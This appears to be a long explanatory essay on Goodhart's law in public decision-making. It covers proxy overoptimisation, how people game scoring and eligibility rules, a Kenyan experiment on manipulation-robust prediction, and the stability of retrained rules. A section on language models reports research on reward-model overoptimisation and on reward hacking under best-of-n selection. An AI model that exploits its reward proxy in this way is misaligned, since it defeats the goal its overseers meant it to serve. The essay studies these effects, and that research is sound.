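They also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user, with a measure of satisfaction that underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scores highest on the measure has a true value of 986, while the best available has 56,539. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right because they chose how the measure would be wrong.

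### Experiments with language models

A public agency can't observe how well it is meeting its real goal, so it can't tell when more optimisation starts to do harm. Researchers who work with language models can avoid this problem by defining the goal themselves.

The standard experiment, called best-of-n, closely resembles the city's search. A language model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring answer. The scoring model is a proxy, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer.

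In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters to judge how good the winning answers really were. Human ratings would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. A simple curve fitted the result:

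gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the entire gain is lost.

Because d grows very slowly with n, the two points can be far apart. By this formula, a proxy that works best with 32 answers would lose its entire gain at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well.

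*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with that kind of error the score would keep rising indefinitely. The paper attributes the fall mainly to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, in which selection reaches cases unlike those behind the original relationship. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

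Later work supports this explanation but does not settle it. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two scoring models, though they could examine only the scores, not the errors themselves. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again found that under ordinary best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, results improved and then worsened as n grew. Results kept improving when the researchers subtracted a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers.

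Gao and colleagues also found that proxies trained on more data did better, but they could not find a simple formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this relationship using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score and recorded that score.

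The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for a plain logarithm and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's exact judgement.

The peak grows very slowly. If it were proportional to √(log M), five hundred times as much data would raise it by about 40 percent.

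Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a model of selection in which the amount of search or the amount of data, whichever is smaller, limits the gain. For best-of-n, this implies that n should grow roughly in proportion to M. Searching ten times as many answers requires about ten times as many comparisons; otherwise the extra search is at best wasted.

No person judged an answer in either experiment. The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. The experiments show how a proxy diverges from a perfectly known goal, so they probably leave out some of the problems a real agency would face.

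### Do administrators search far enough for this to matter?

A council choosing among five bids will hardly ever encounter a one-in-a-million error, so these results may seem to concern only machines that search thousands of options.

The mathematics partly supports this objection. In one example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the goal and the error both have power-law tails, and harm appears only when the rule selects about one case in 4 million. The corrupt database also does little damage in small searches. When the city picks from ten records, the expected danger of its pick is 1.52 instead of 1.54. An official who makes a thousand such choices will get about ten of them wrong.

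But the ratio e/a depends on more than how rare errors are. Suppose one bid in ten overstates its quality by enough to win. The winner's expected quality then peaks at 0.69 with five bids and falls to 0.54 with ten and 0.23 with twenty, so adding bids can make the choice worse even when the field is small.

Something similar happens with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers systems that propose several movements and carry out the one with the highest score. As the number of proposals grew, the winning score was increasingly likely to be an overestimate. The researchers tested remedies with only 75 proposals, and choosing less strictly by the top score helped only modestly.

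Many public rules also select from very large sets of records, such as DWP's 1.4 million benefit advances in a year. If a model referred the riskiest 1 percent for review, and a fault pushed one record in 1,000 to the top of the ranking, 1,400 of the 14,000 people referred would be there because of the fault. The 1 percent and one-in-1,000 rates are invented.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective a decision can safely be under power-law error. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, the decision should select no fewer than roughly the top half. At 0.99 it can select as few as the top 14 percent, and selecting only the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few administrative scores come close to that, so by this rule of thumb selection would become risky long before it reached the extreme tail.

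The rule of thumb is much too strict for other kinds of error. The corrupt database has a correlation of 0.95, so under this rule the city would select about a third of all buildings. But the average danger is highest when the city selects a little under 1 percent. The bell-curve score has a correlation of only 0.71 and no turning point. Agencies usually report a score's correlation across all cases, but they cannot locate the turning point from that figure.

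Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to make the real outcome worse, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They also think that, under strong optimisation, harmful divergence between the measure and the real outcome is plausibly the default. The theorems they rely on don't establish this, since the worst outcomes appear only in specially constructed cases. Their claim about prediction is stronger, although Gao and colleagues did forecast the decline from smaller searches. Gao's team could do so because they had the gold score, which stood in for the real outcome.

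An agency can get something similar from an independent check, meaning a measurement of the goal that the people being judged cannot influence and the rule did not produce. The chance of finding corrupt records depends on which cases the agency checks. If the city inspects the top 1 percent of its buildings, a tenth of the records for those buildings are corrupt. Thoroughly examining 30 of those buildings at random has a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one corrupt record, compared with 3 percent if the city draws the 30 from all its buildings.

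## What happens when people adjust the data a rule reads about them?

Someone who knows that a record affects a payment has a reason to change it, and a stronger reason the more the payment depends on it. The error in the data then grows as the agency relies more on the data, whereas a corrupt record stays the same however heavily the agency relies on it.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) presents a small model of this problem. Most of its examples are commercial, such as search rankings and online reviews, but it also mentions citizens who try to game the eligibility rule for a government programme.

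Suppose that a city wants to pay each household according to its true need, θ, which it can't observe. It sees only reported data, x, such as declared income and savings, scaled so that a higher x suggests greater need. The city pays

payment = w × x + a constant,

where w is the weight it puts on the data. Households know this, and report

x = θ + m × w × g.

Here g is a household's gaming ability, which may reflect skill, spare time, a good adviser or a willingness to cheat. Manipulability, m, is the same for every household but varies with the kind of data. It is low for a date of birth and high for spending that nobody checks.

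The term m × w × g comes from the household's weighing of reward against cost. Raising x by s brings in an extra w × s. Suppose this costs s²/(2mg), so that each further step costs more than the last. The household continues until the cost of the next step, s/(mg), equals its reward, w, which happens when s = m × w × g. If the weight is zero, no household raises x, and the data show true need exactly.

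If all households had the same gaming ability, they would all inflate their data by the same amount, and the city could correct for it by lowering the constant. The problem arises because households differ in gaming ability. With m = 3 and a weight of 1, a household with average gaming ability and need 1 above average has data 1 above average, while a household with average need and gaming ability 1 above average has data 3 above average. At a weight of one third, both households' data are 1 above average, so the city can't tell them apart.

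### How much weight is best?

Let need and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated, with m = 3. The constant takes care of the averages. The error in a household's payment is then 3w² × g − (1 − w) × θ, and the average squared error, or loss, is

loss = (1 − w)² + 9w⁴.

The first term arises because a cautious rule pays needy households too little and the others too much. The second term is the damage from gaming. It grows with the fourth power of w because a higher weight makes households inflate their data more and makes the city pay more for each unit of inflation.

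A city that fitted its rule to records from before anyone had a reason to game them would choose a weight of 1, which gives zero loss on those records. Once households respond, that weight gives a loss of 9, while ignoring the data and paying every household the same amount gives a loss of 1. The best weight is then one third, with a loss of 5/9, and any weight above about 0.54 is worse than ignoring the data.

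Frankel and Kartik split the loss into two parts. The first is the error that would remain even if the city made the best possible use of the data it receives. The second is the further loss from not making the best use of those data, given how households are reporting.

| Weight w | Share of variation in the data that is real need | Loss from poor information | Loss from how the city uses it | Total loss |
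|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 8.10 | 9.00 |

So the data are perfect only when the city makes no use of them. The best weight accepts some loss of each kind.

The best weight depends on who is good at gaming the data. If the neediest households are the worst at it, perhaps because they can't afford an adviser, the data become even less useful. With a correlation of −0.5 between need and gaming ability, the best weight falls to 0.25 and the loss rises to 0.74. With a correlation of +0.5, the best weight is about 0.39 and the loss about 0.30. The best weight also depends on m. When m is 1 instead of 3, and need and gaming ability are again uncorrelated, the best weight is 0.59.

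Frankel and Kartik's model is better evidence for the direction of the correction than for its size. They describe it as deliberately stylised, and they consider only rules that multiply the data by a fixed weight. Few agencies know m or how much gaming ability varies.

### Why is the best weight hard to keep?

When the city gives reports a weight of one third, households report x = θ + g. An analyst who studied these reports would find that half of x best predicts need, so the city appears to be wasting information by using a lower weight.

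The analyst is right for one round. If the city raises the weight to one half while households report as before, the loss falls from 0.56 to 0.50. Then households notice the bigger reward and inflate their data further, and the loss rises to 0.81.

The city therefore has to commit in advance to giving the data less weight than they seem to justify. An agency that regularly re-estimates its weight from the latest data can't keep that commitment. Frankel and Kartik prove that even a weight that exactly fits the data it produces is too high. In their example, with m = 1, that weight is 0.68, while the best weight is 0.59.

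The loss is 1 at full weight, 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at the best weight. The city therefore gets most of the benefit by allowing for gaming at all, and moving from 0.68 to the best weight adds little. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter far more in some special cases, where the people with the highest true values are nearly always the worst at gaming.

A government can probably keep the commitment more easily than a bank can. A bank that ignores useful information loses customers to rivals that use it, but a benefits agency usually has no rivals. The agency is more likely to face political pressure, because anyone with access to the records can show that it pays too little to households that appear needy. A formula in a statute, like the one for Social Security increases, is harder to change under that pressure than a model the agency controls.

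Ball (2024), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies another way to keep the commitment. One body combines several pieces of data about a person into a score, and a separate decision-maker sees only the score. The scoring body gives some pieces of data too little weight, to discourage people from distorting them, and others too much, so that the score is still right on average. The decision-maker would want to undo this weighting if it saw all the data, but it can't do so from the score alone. In Ball's model, this makes decisions more accurate than if the decision-maker saw all the data, but less accurate than if it could keep the commitment without this help.

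A statistics office could fill this role for a benefits agency. But the official dealing with a claimant couldn't see which record had lowered the score, so they would struggle to explain a refusal or spot a mistake.

### Can it help if everybody games the rule?

In credit scoring, the opposite advice is sometimes right. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy consider a lender that predicts repayment from a single figure about each borrower. Borrowers can leave the figure alone or raise it by one fixed amount, at a cost that varies from person to person.

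If the reward is large enough that even the borrower who finds it hardest to raise the figure does so, everyone raises it by the same amount. The lender then lowers the constant in its formula and predicts as accurately as if nobody had manipulated anything. When the figure is a strong predictor of repayment, the lender may therefore do best to put more weight on it than it would with honest data, so that the last few honest borrowers raise their figures too.

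The case for extra weight depends on manipulation having a fixed size. It disappeared when Gamba and Hennesy let borrowers choose how much to manipulate, with a cost that rises at each step, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. Gamba and Hennesy rely on proofs and numerical examples, with no data from real borrowers.

Suppose that claimants can add 2 units to their apparent need by getting a standard letter from a doctor, and that the agency gives the data full weight. If a share p of claimants know about the letter, regardless of their need, it adds 4 × p × (1 − p) to the loss. That is 1 when half of them know, 0.36 when nine tenths do and 0 when they all do. The agency could therefore remove this loss by telling every claimant about the letter, but that would be an uncomfortable policy for a public body.

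When nine tenths of claimants know the trick, the agency has to lower everyone's payment by 1.8 to keep the average right. Claimants with a letter then get 0.2 too much, and the tenth without one get 1.8 too little. The rule is more accurate overall than when only half of claimants knew the trick, but those who still don't know it are underpaid by more. Even when everyone knows it, claimants spend time and money on letters that no longer give the agency any information.

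### What changes when the rule is a yes-or-no line?

Many public rules set a cutoff and accept everyone who passes it. Computer scientists use the term "strategic classification" for the problem of choosing such a rule when people can change their data in response.

Suppose a household qualifies for a £200 grant with a need score of 60 or more, and each false point takes effort and risk worth £20. Any household that truly scores at least 50 can reach the line without losing more than it gains. If the city foresees this and raises the line to 70, it accepts exactly the households that truly score at least 60, as it originally intended. But a household that truly scores 60 must now add 10 false points, which takes effort and risk worth the full £200 grant.

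The remedy fails when false points cost some households more than others. If well-advised households pay £10 for each false point and the rest pay £40, the advised can add 20 points and the others only 5. With the line at 70, an advised household qualifies with a true score of 50, while an unadvised household needs 65. Unadvised households with true scores from 60 to 64 lose a grant that the city meant them to have. As before, the grant depends partly on a household's ability to game the score as well as its need, but this affects only people near the line.

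A household that cheats has no reason to change its score further once it has passed the eligibility cutoff. Scores therefore tend to pile up just on the eligible side of the cutoff, with a gap just short of it. An auditor can look for this pattern without knowing anyone's true score.

A city could also give households near the cutoff a chance of the grant instead of a certainty, so that one more false point gains them less. Frankel and Kartik note that two computer scientists, Braverman and Garg, argued for this kind of random allocation in 2019. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out an objection in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*: people could no longer know how the agency will judge them, and letting them know is a main purpose of publishing a rule.

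### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them based on what it recorded. The app imitated lenders that judge borrowers by their phone records, but the researchers also had in mind welfare programmes that must infer who is poor.

The appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a newer version of the study, gives the details. The participants were adults with smartphones who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each week the researchers randomly assigned each of them a task. In some weeks there was nothing to do, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others the app rewarded a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening, up to a limit of 1,000.

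The researchers used these single-behaviour weeks to measure how much people change each kind of data for a given reward, which is usually guessed. They estimated that the same reward would change the number of texts sent about 14 times as much as it would change the number of calls made.

In the final phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly varied two things:

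- **The rule.** A standard rule used the weights that best fitted normal behaviour. A robust rule used the weights that would fit best after people had responded to them, given the measured costs of shifting each behaviour.
- **What people knew.** Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

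For income, the standard rule deducted about half a shilling for each text sent, whereas the robust rule deducted about a tenth. Frankel and Kartik's argument also supports the smaller deduction, since texts are easy to manipulate.

In the 2020 version of the study, disclosing the formula reduced predictive performance by 23 percent on average for the standard rules and by about 8 percent for the robust rules.

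The average does not show the large differences between rules. Björkegren and colleagues used their fitted model to predict the typical error of each rule. For income, disclosure raises the predicted error from $3.57 to $3.88 under the standard rule, but only from $3.58 to $3.59 under the robust rule. For scores on an intelligence test, disclosure adds less than two cents to the predicted error under either rule. So an agency may need to protect some of its scores from gaming much more than others.

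Running an experiment on every piece of data would be slow, so the researchers also surveyed people about how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. A robust income rule built from these answers has a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure. It achieves about four fifths of the improvement that a rule built from the experimental estimates does.

The participants in the experiment were volunteers, each task lasted a week and nobody stood to lose a benefit. People with months to prepare and more to gain might game a rule much more heavily. On the other hand, the app openly invited participants to change their behaviour without penalty, while a real agency would at least threaten a penalty.

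A simulation in the 2020 paper shows why an agency might reject a robust rule even when it needs one. On data from before any manipulation, the standard rule has an average squared error of 0.27, compared with 9.16 for the robust rule. After people respond to the rules, the standard rule's error is 3,961 and the robust rule's is 1.94. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to make standard methods fail, so the size of the gap is little guide to real cases. But an agency that compares the two rules on past records will pick the wrong one whenever manipulation is severe enough.

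The robust rule also needs roughly correct estimates of what manipulation costs people. When the simulation doubles those estimates and ignores how one behaviour affects the cost of another, the error rises from 1.94 to 10.8, which is still far below 3,961.

### What have welfare programmes found?

The evidence from working welfare programmes concerns scores and questionnaires, not AI. Colombia used a score to decide which households were poor enough for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), whose findings Björkegren and colleagues cite, studied what happened after local officials learned how the rule worked. They estimated that the resulting manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people who moved or hid their assets, or borrowed and lent children to change their apparent household size.

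The 7 percent figure can't be compared directly with the losses in Kenya, because it measures money, not accuracy. It shows that gaming can be large when the reward is worth having. Colombia is also a mixed case because local officials played a role, and an official can alter a record without the household's help.

People may begin to adjust their answers even before they know what a rule is. Björkegren and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Banerjee and others in which a census included a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people who had been asked that question under-reported their televisions by 16 percent to seem poorer. Owning a television is easy to deny, so by Frankel and Kartik's reasoning the answer deserves less weight than something harder to fake, even if it predicts wealth better on honest data.

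Asking about many possessions may make each lie matter less, but using more indicators can also make targeting worse when the people running a programme are corrupt, because it becomes harder to verify who is eligible. Björkegren and colleagues cite this finding from 2013 work by Niehaus and others.

### Is a higher score always gaming?

So far, every change in the data has been a false one, but people sometimes respond to a rule by doing what it is meant to encourage. Suppose the city rates buildings for safety and publishes the ratings. A landlord could improve a building's rating by painting over a rusty boiler, but replacing the boiler would also make the building safer.

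The model changes a good deal if some of the response is real. Let the city want its rating to match the building's safety after the landlord has responded, and let half of every increase in the data be a true improvement. With m = 3, the loss becomes

loss = (1 − w)² + 9w² × (w − ½)².

The best weight is now about 0.6, nearly twice as high as before, and the loss is only 0.19. If the whole increase is real, the best weight is 1 and the loss is zero. The city therefore needs to know what landlords do to raise their ratings, because the same rise in the data can justify either more weight or less. An independent check on a random sample of buildings would help the city decide which.

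Even this may understate the case for a higher weight, because the formula counts only the accuracy of the rating. A city that also values safer buildings should put more weight on the data to encourage repairs, though counting the money landlords waste on paint would be a reason to put less.

A decision-maker can have good reason to select people who are skilled at gaming its rule. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a college that selects students by a test and may want to reward skill in preparing for it, because that skill may also help with later courses. In their model, with m = 3, the advice to rely less on the data reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 57 percent of what the college is looking for. For most welfare programmes, that share should be close to zero, because being good at filling in forms is no reason to receive more help.

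Some programmes are a partial exception because they make claimants do something tedious, such as queue in person, on the theory that only people who really need the help will put up with it. Willingness to respond to the rule is then evidence of need. The theory fails if the neediest people are also those who can't take a morning off work.

### Is it better to keep the rule secret?

Many organisations respond to gaming by hiding the rule and updating it from time to time, which Björkegren and colleagues call the industry approach. In their experiment, secrecy was about three times as valuable for the standard rules as for the robust ones. Much of the apparent need for secrecy therefore came from using a rule that made no allowance for gaming.

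People can also learn rules that an agency keeps secret. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how the enforcement worked and evade it better, according to work by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak that Björkegren and colleagues cite. An agency that gets little feedback on its decisions may take years to notice that people have learned its rule.

A partial leak of a rule can do more harm than publishing it. In the example of the doctor's letter, the loss is greatest when half of claimants know the trick and disappears when all of them do, so publishing the rule after a partial leak would improve accuracy. Publication is more likely to do harm, as it did in Kenya, if some claimants remain much better at gaming the rule than others even when everyone knows it. An agency therefore has to consider whether disclosure would even out the gaming or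 only increase it.

Keeping a rule secret also harms people who can't guess it, in ways that don't appear in any measure of accuracy. A claimant who doesn't know that the agency relies on an old address can't correct it, and a landlord who doesn't know that boilers count towards the rating has less reason to replace one. Secrecy therefore discourages honest corrections and real repairs as well as gaming. It may also be unlawful, because the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that use their data.

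Secrecy is easiest to defend for a check on forged documents, where honest applicants have little to correct and nothing to improve. It is much harder to defend for a score used to decide who is poor, because errors in the records are common and the people affected have few other ways to find them. An agency can estimate how much accuracy it would lose by publishing a rule without actually publishing it. As in Kenya, it can pay a sample of people to change their data and base the estimate on how much they change it.

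## Does retraining on fresh data settle the rule or set it swinging?

When people learn to game a rule, agencies usually retrain it on recent data. Sometimes the rule reaches a stable point after a few rounds, where retraining no longer changes it because it already fits the data that results from its use. In other cases, the rule swings back and forth for as long as the agency keeps retraining it.

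The gaming model can do either. What follows is an illustration, not a finding about any agency. As before, the city gives reported data a weight w, and households inflate their reports in proportion to m × w, where m is manipulability. Every January an analyst works out which weight would have best predicted true need in the past year, using audits of a random sample of households. If need and gaming ability vary equally and independently, that weight is the share of the variation in reports that reflects real need:

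new weight = 1 / (1 + m² × w²).

Suppose m is 3 and the city starts with a weight of 1, the weight it would use if nobody gamed the data. Only a tenth of the variation in the reports is then real, so the analyst cuts the weight to 0.10. Gaming then brings little benefit, so the next reports are nearly honest and the analyst raises the weight to 0.92. The next two weights are 0.12 and 0.89, and over time the weights settle into alternating between 0.87 and 0.13.

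Each analyst reads the latest data correctly. When the weight rises to 0.87, those data imply a loss (average squared error in payments) of only 0.13, but the loss is 5.24 once households respond. In the low-weight years the loss is 0.76, so the average is 3, compared with 1 for ignoring the data and paying everyone the same. The stable weight is about 0.40, with a loss of about 0.60, but retraining never reaches it unless the city starts there.

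Under this alternation, a household with average need and a gaming ability 1 above average receives an overpayment of about 2.3 one year and 0.05 the next.

### Why the weight alternates

If the city's weight is slightly above the stable weight, retraining moves it below and multiplies its distance from the stable weight by 2 × (1 − stable weight). The distance shrinks if the stable weight is above one half, which happens when m is below 2. When m is above 2, the distance grows until the rule reaches a cycle.

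In that cycle, each of the two weights has to be the best fit to the reports that the other one causes:

first weight × (1 + m² × second weight²) = 1

second weight × (1 + m² × first weight²) = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the weights multiply to 1/m², and substituting this into either equation shows that they sum to 1. The average loss over the cycle is (m² − 3)/2, so regular retraining is worse than ignoring the data once m exceeds about 2.24.

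| Manipulability m | Stable weight | Loss at the stable weight | Where retraining leads | Average loss under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | The stable weight | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | The stable weight | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.87 and 0.13 in turn | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.93 and 0.07 in turn | 6.50 |

A city can stop this cycle without knowing m. If it moves only halfway to the analyst's new weight each year, the weights for m = 3 are 1, 0.55, 0.41, 0.40. A central bank that lowers its gain is being cautious in the same way. The cycle also disappears if the city adopts each new weight in full but households react slowly, closing only half the gap each year.

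We can also fit the weight to all the reports so far instead of only the latest. The weight then settles more slowly, because the first year's heavy gaming stays in the data, and the tenth weight is about 0.38. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that retraining with data from earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

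### The general condition

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining settles for any rule whose predictions alter the data. Gaming is one special case. Their condition combines three quantities:

- Sensitivity is how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the points to turn one set into the other.
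- Smoothness limits how much the slope of the error curve can change when the rule or a data point moves by one unit. (The error curve plots a rule's prediction error against its settings, and its lowest point is the best-fitting rule.)
- Curvature is how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its lowest point.

The ratio that matters is

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness / curvature.

Suppose two versions of a rule are one unit apart. The data they cause differ by at most the sensitivity, which changes the slope of the error curve by at most sensitivity × smoothness. The more sharply the curve bends, the less its lowest point moves in response, so the two retrained rules are at most ρ apart. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two rules closer together, and they all end up at a single stable point.

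The speed of convergence depends heavily on ρ. Removing 99 percent of the initial distance from the stable point takes at most 7 rounds of retraining when ρ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. An agency that retrains once a year could therefore need up to 44 years in the second case and 459 in the third, which hardly counts as settling.

Perdomo and colleagues also give a simple example of what happens above 1. A model predicts a single number, and the outcome is 1 + ρ × prediction. It might be a forecast of calls to a city hotline, in thousands, where the city adds staff to match the forecast and shorter waits bring in more callers. Retraining sets the next forecast equal to the latest outcome. Starting from 0, the forecasts are:

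- 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, when ρ is 0.5
- 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, when ρ is 1
- 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, when ρ is 2.

In the last case a stable forecast does exist, at −1, but retraining moves away from it from any other starting point.

Retraining may not settle even if the data react only slightly to the rule. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the error curve is a straight line instead of a bowl, the rule can jump between 1 and −1 for ever, however weakly the data respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that settling is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three conditions fails.

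Sudden jumps in how people respond can prevent retraining from settling. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. No stable rule exists, and the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0. Public services often create such jumps because they act at a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level.

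The condition on ρ guarantees that retraining settles even in the worst case, but retraining often settles without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people, in which borrowers could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly, but failed to settle when they reacted strongly. A gentler method, which takes one small step per round, also settled at the weaker levels of reaction, even though none of the levels tested met the theorem's condition for that method. The simulated borrowers followed a formula, so these results provide little evidence of how strongly real people react.

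These results also assume that each retraining uses unlimited data. With a finite sample, the rule ends up fluctuating near the stable point. The number of records required by the original analysis grows exponentially with the number of features.

### A stable rule can still be a bad one

Retraining stops when the rule fits the data it produces, even if another rule would have produced better data. In the gaming model with m = 3, for instance, the stable weight is 0.40, but the best weight is one third.

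Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when the prediction is 50 percent, and each point added to the prediction raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. The stable prediction is about 63.3 percent, which is also the true chance it produces. But a prediction of 70 percent has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the true chance is then only 65 percent, because it pushes the coin further from 50-50 and makes it easier to predict.

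Even the most accurate rule may be a poor target for a public body. A bank could in principle predict defaults more accurately by charging weak borrowers so much interest that nearly all of them default. A hospital's self-fulfilling forecast of a patient's death can also remain stable under retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable rule is close to the most accurate one when the error curve bends sharply enough and the data react weakly to the rule. Without such conditions the two can be very far apart, and Farina and Perdomo cite constructed cases in which the stable rule has the largest error of all possible rules.

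### Can an agency find a stable rule when people react strongly?

When retraining fails above ρ = 1, there is probably no other fast method that always finds the stable rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding it is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds it. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone, is equally hard.

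Finding a stable rule becomes hard almost exactly where the guarantee for retraining ends, at ρ = 1. The more precisely an agency wants to locate the rule, the closer ρ gets to 1 in the hard cases. For a tolerance of 0.001 on the paper's scale, some hard cases have a ρ of no more than about 1.07. Hard cases can involve a simple squared error and data that shift in proportion to the rule's settings. The problem remains tractable in a very narrow range just above 1, and Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm for part of that range.

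They also prove that an algorithm that can learn about the problem only by refitting the model needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD.

These statements concern the hardest cases and rules with many settings. The gaming model has only one weight, so anyone who knew m could easily calculate the stable value of 0.40. An agency can also force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty for large weights, which makes the error curve bend more sharply. But Anagnostides and colleagues point out that the penalty changes the problem and may remove the stable rules that were worth finding.

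### Stability as an average over many rules

Farina and Perdomo appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a large family of ordinary learning methods achieves a form of stability no matter how strongly or abruptly people react.

The methods in this family have "no regret". Regret is an agency's total error over many rounds minus the total error of the single rule that would have done best on the same data. A method has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Small updates can achieve this, and so can refitting the rule to all past data if the error curve bends enough.

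The stable outcome is a mixture of rules. The agency keeps every rule it has used and picks one at random each time it deploys one. No single rule would then have a noticeably lower average error on the data this mixture produces.

In the example where no stable rule exists, an agency that starts with a prediction of 0 and always fits the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1, and is wrong by 1 every time. If it instead fits the average of all past outcomes, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes still switch between 0 and 1, but in equal numbers, and no fixed prediction would do better on them than 1/2.

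By contrast, the two-weight cycle in the gaming model is not stable even as a mixture. On the pooled reports from high-weight and low-weight years, a constant weight of 0.22 would have given the city a loss of 0.78, far below its actual loss of 3. Retraining on only the latest data is therefore not a no-regret method.

The two 2026 results are compatible because they address different problems. Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is hard to find *one* rule that fits the data it causes. Farina and Perdomo require only that a collection of rules fits, on average, the data that the whole collection causes, so individual rules may fit their own data badly.

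This weaker form of stability has a drawback for a government. If the agency draws a rule at random, two claimants with identical records may get different decisions because they applied in different weeks.

The theorem also assumes that the error and the range of possible rules are bounded. In the hotline example with ρ = 2, fitting all past outcomes slows the forecasts' growth from 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, but they still climb without end. If the city caps the forecast at 10, the forecast rises to 10 and stays there while 21,000 people call. That forecast counts as stable because no permitted forecast fits the data better. Here the cap stops the growth, whereas Farina and Perdomo present their theorem as explaining why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback.

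### What survives repeated retraining

A rule often influences only part of what the data record. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that each outcome has one component that doesn't depend on the model, the stable signal, and another that echoes the model's own score. One of his examples is the time people spend watching a video, which depends on its quality but also on how prominently the platform displays it. In the simplest version,

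outcome = stable signal + β × current score,

where β is the strength of the echo. The next score equals the latest outcome divided by 1 + δ, where δ is a penalty on large scores that the agency chooses. Retraining then settles whenever β, ignoring its sign, is less than 1 + δ, and the final score is

stable signal / (1 + δ − β).

If β is 2, retraining without a penalty diverges. With a penalty of 4, a building whose stable signal is 3 ends up with a score of 1, and one whose signal is 6 with a score of 2. Both scores are too low, but their order is right. That is enough for a city that only needs to know which buildings to inspect first, but not for a benefits agency that turns the score into a payment.

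The penalised rule is also much better here than the rule that fits its own data exactly. With a β of 2 and no penalty, the formula gives a stable score equal to the negative of the signal, so the stable rule would rank the most dangerous buildings as the safest.

If β is constant, each change in the scores is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. The agency can therefore calculate β after two rounds of retraining and use it to recover the level of the original signal.

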